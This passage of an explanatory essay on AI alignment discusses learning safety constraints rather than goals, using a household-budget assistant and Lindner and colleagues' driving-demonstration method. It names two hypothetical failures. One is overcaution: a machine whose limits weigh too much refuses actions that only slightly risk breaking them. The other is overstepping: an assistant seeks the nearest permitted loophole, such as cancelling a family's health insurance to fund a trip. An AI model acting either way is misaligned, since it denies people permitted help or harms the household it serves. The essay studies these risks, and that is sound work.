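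If the assistant may never put the household into debt, the worst it can do is spend all €10,000 on holidays, which leaves the value at 10 points. If it has learned the limit slightly wrong and allows €1,000 of debt, the worst case falls to 9. With no limit on debt, an assistant that cared only about holidays could keep making the household worse off indefinitely.

Sometimes an observer can learn limits without learning what anyone is trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers drivers who have different destinations and styles but all drive safely. Suppose one averages 2 hard brakes and 6 close passes an hour, and another averages 6 and 2. If harm is a weighted sum of such features, any mixture of the two is also safe, so a machine can average 4 of each. It should not average 6 of each, because although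 that might be safe, some set of limits that fits both drivers would forbid it.

This applies the idea of a learnable claim to safety, since the machine does only what every remaining possibility allows. The guarantee holds even if the drivers are bad at reaching their destinations. Lindner and colleagues show that inferring a reward function from the same kind of driving can produce unsafe behaviour. Their method still needs the normative assumption that every demonstration was safe, and a single reckless driver in the data would make the limits too loose.

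Limits have weaknesses that better learning may not remove. A machine with a strong goal will look for the nearest plan that the limits allow. For example, the household's assistant can't borrow, but it could cancel the health insurance to pay for another trip. A list of limits can also be incomplete, just as a list of goals can, and the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then applies to whatever the list leaves out.

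*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests drawing on how people handle gaps in contracts. No contract covers everything, so employees also consider which actions their community thinks are wrong. A machine that did the same would treat cancelling a family's insurance without asking as unacceptable, even if nobody had mentioned insurance. To do this, it would have to learn a great deal about people, but less than it would need to plan their future for them.

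Limits also need the right weight. A large enough reward will outweigh a limit with too little weight, but if a limit has too much, the machine may refuse any action that slightly risks breaking it. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake for this reason. He also wants people to restrict what machines can do, so that safety doesn't depend on limits alone. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on machines smarter than people to turn down power.

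Even limits that worked perfectly would only rule out bad futures. If Forethought is right that the best futures are a small target, someone would still have to aim for them. Christiano's narrow assistants would leave that to people, who could work out what they want as they go, while an ambitious value learner would have to learn what people want before it started aiming.
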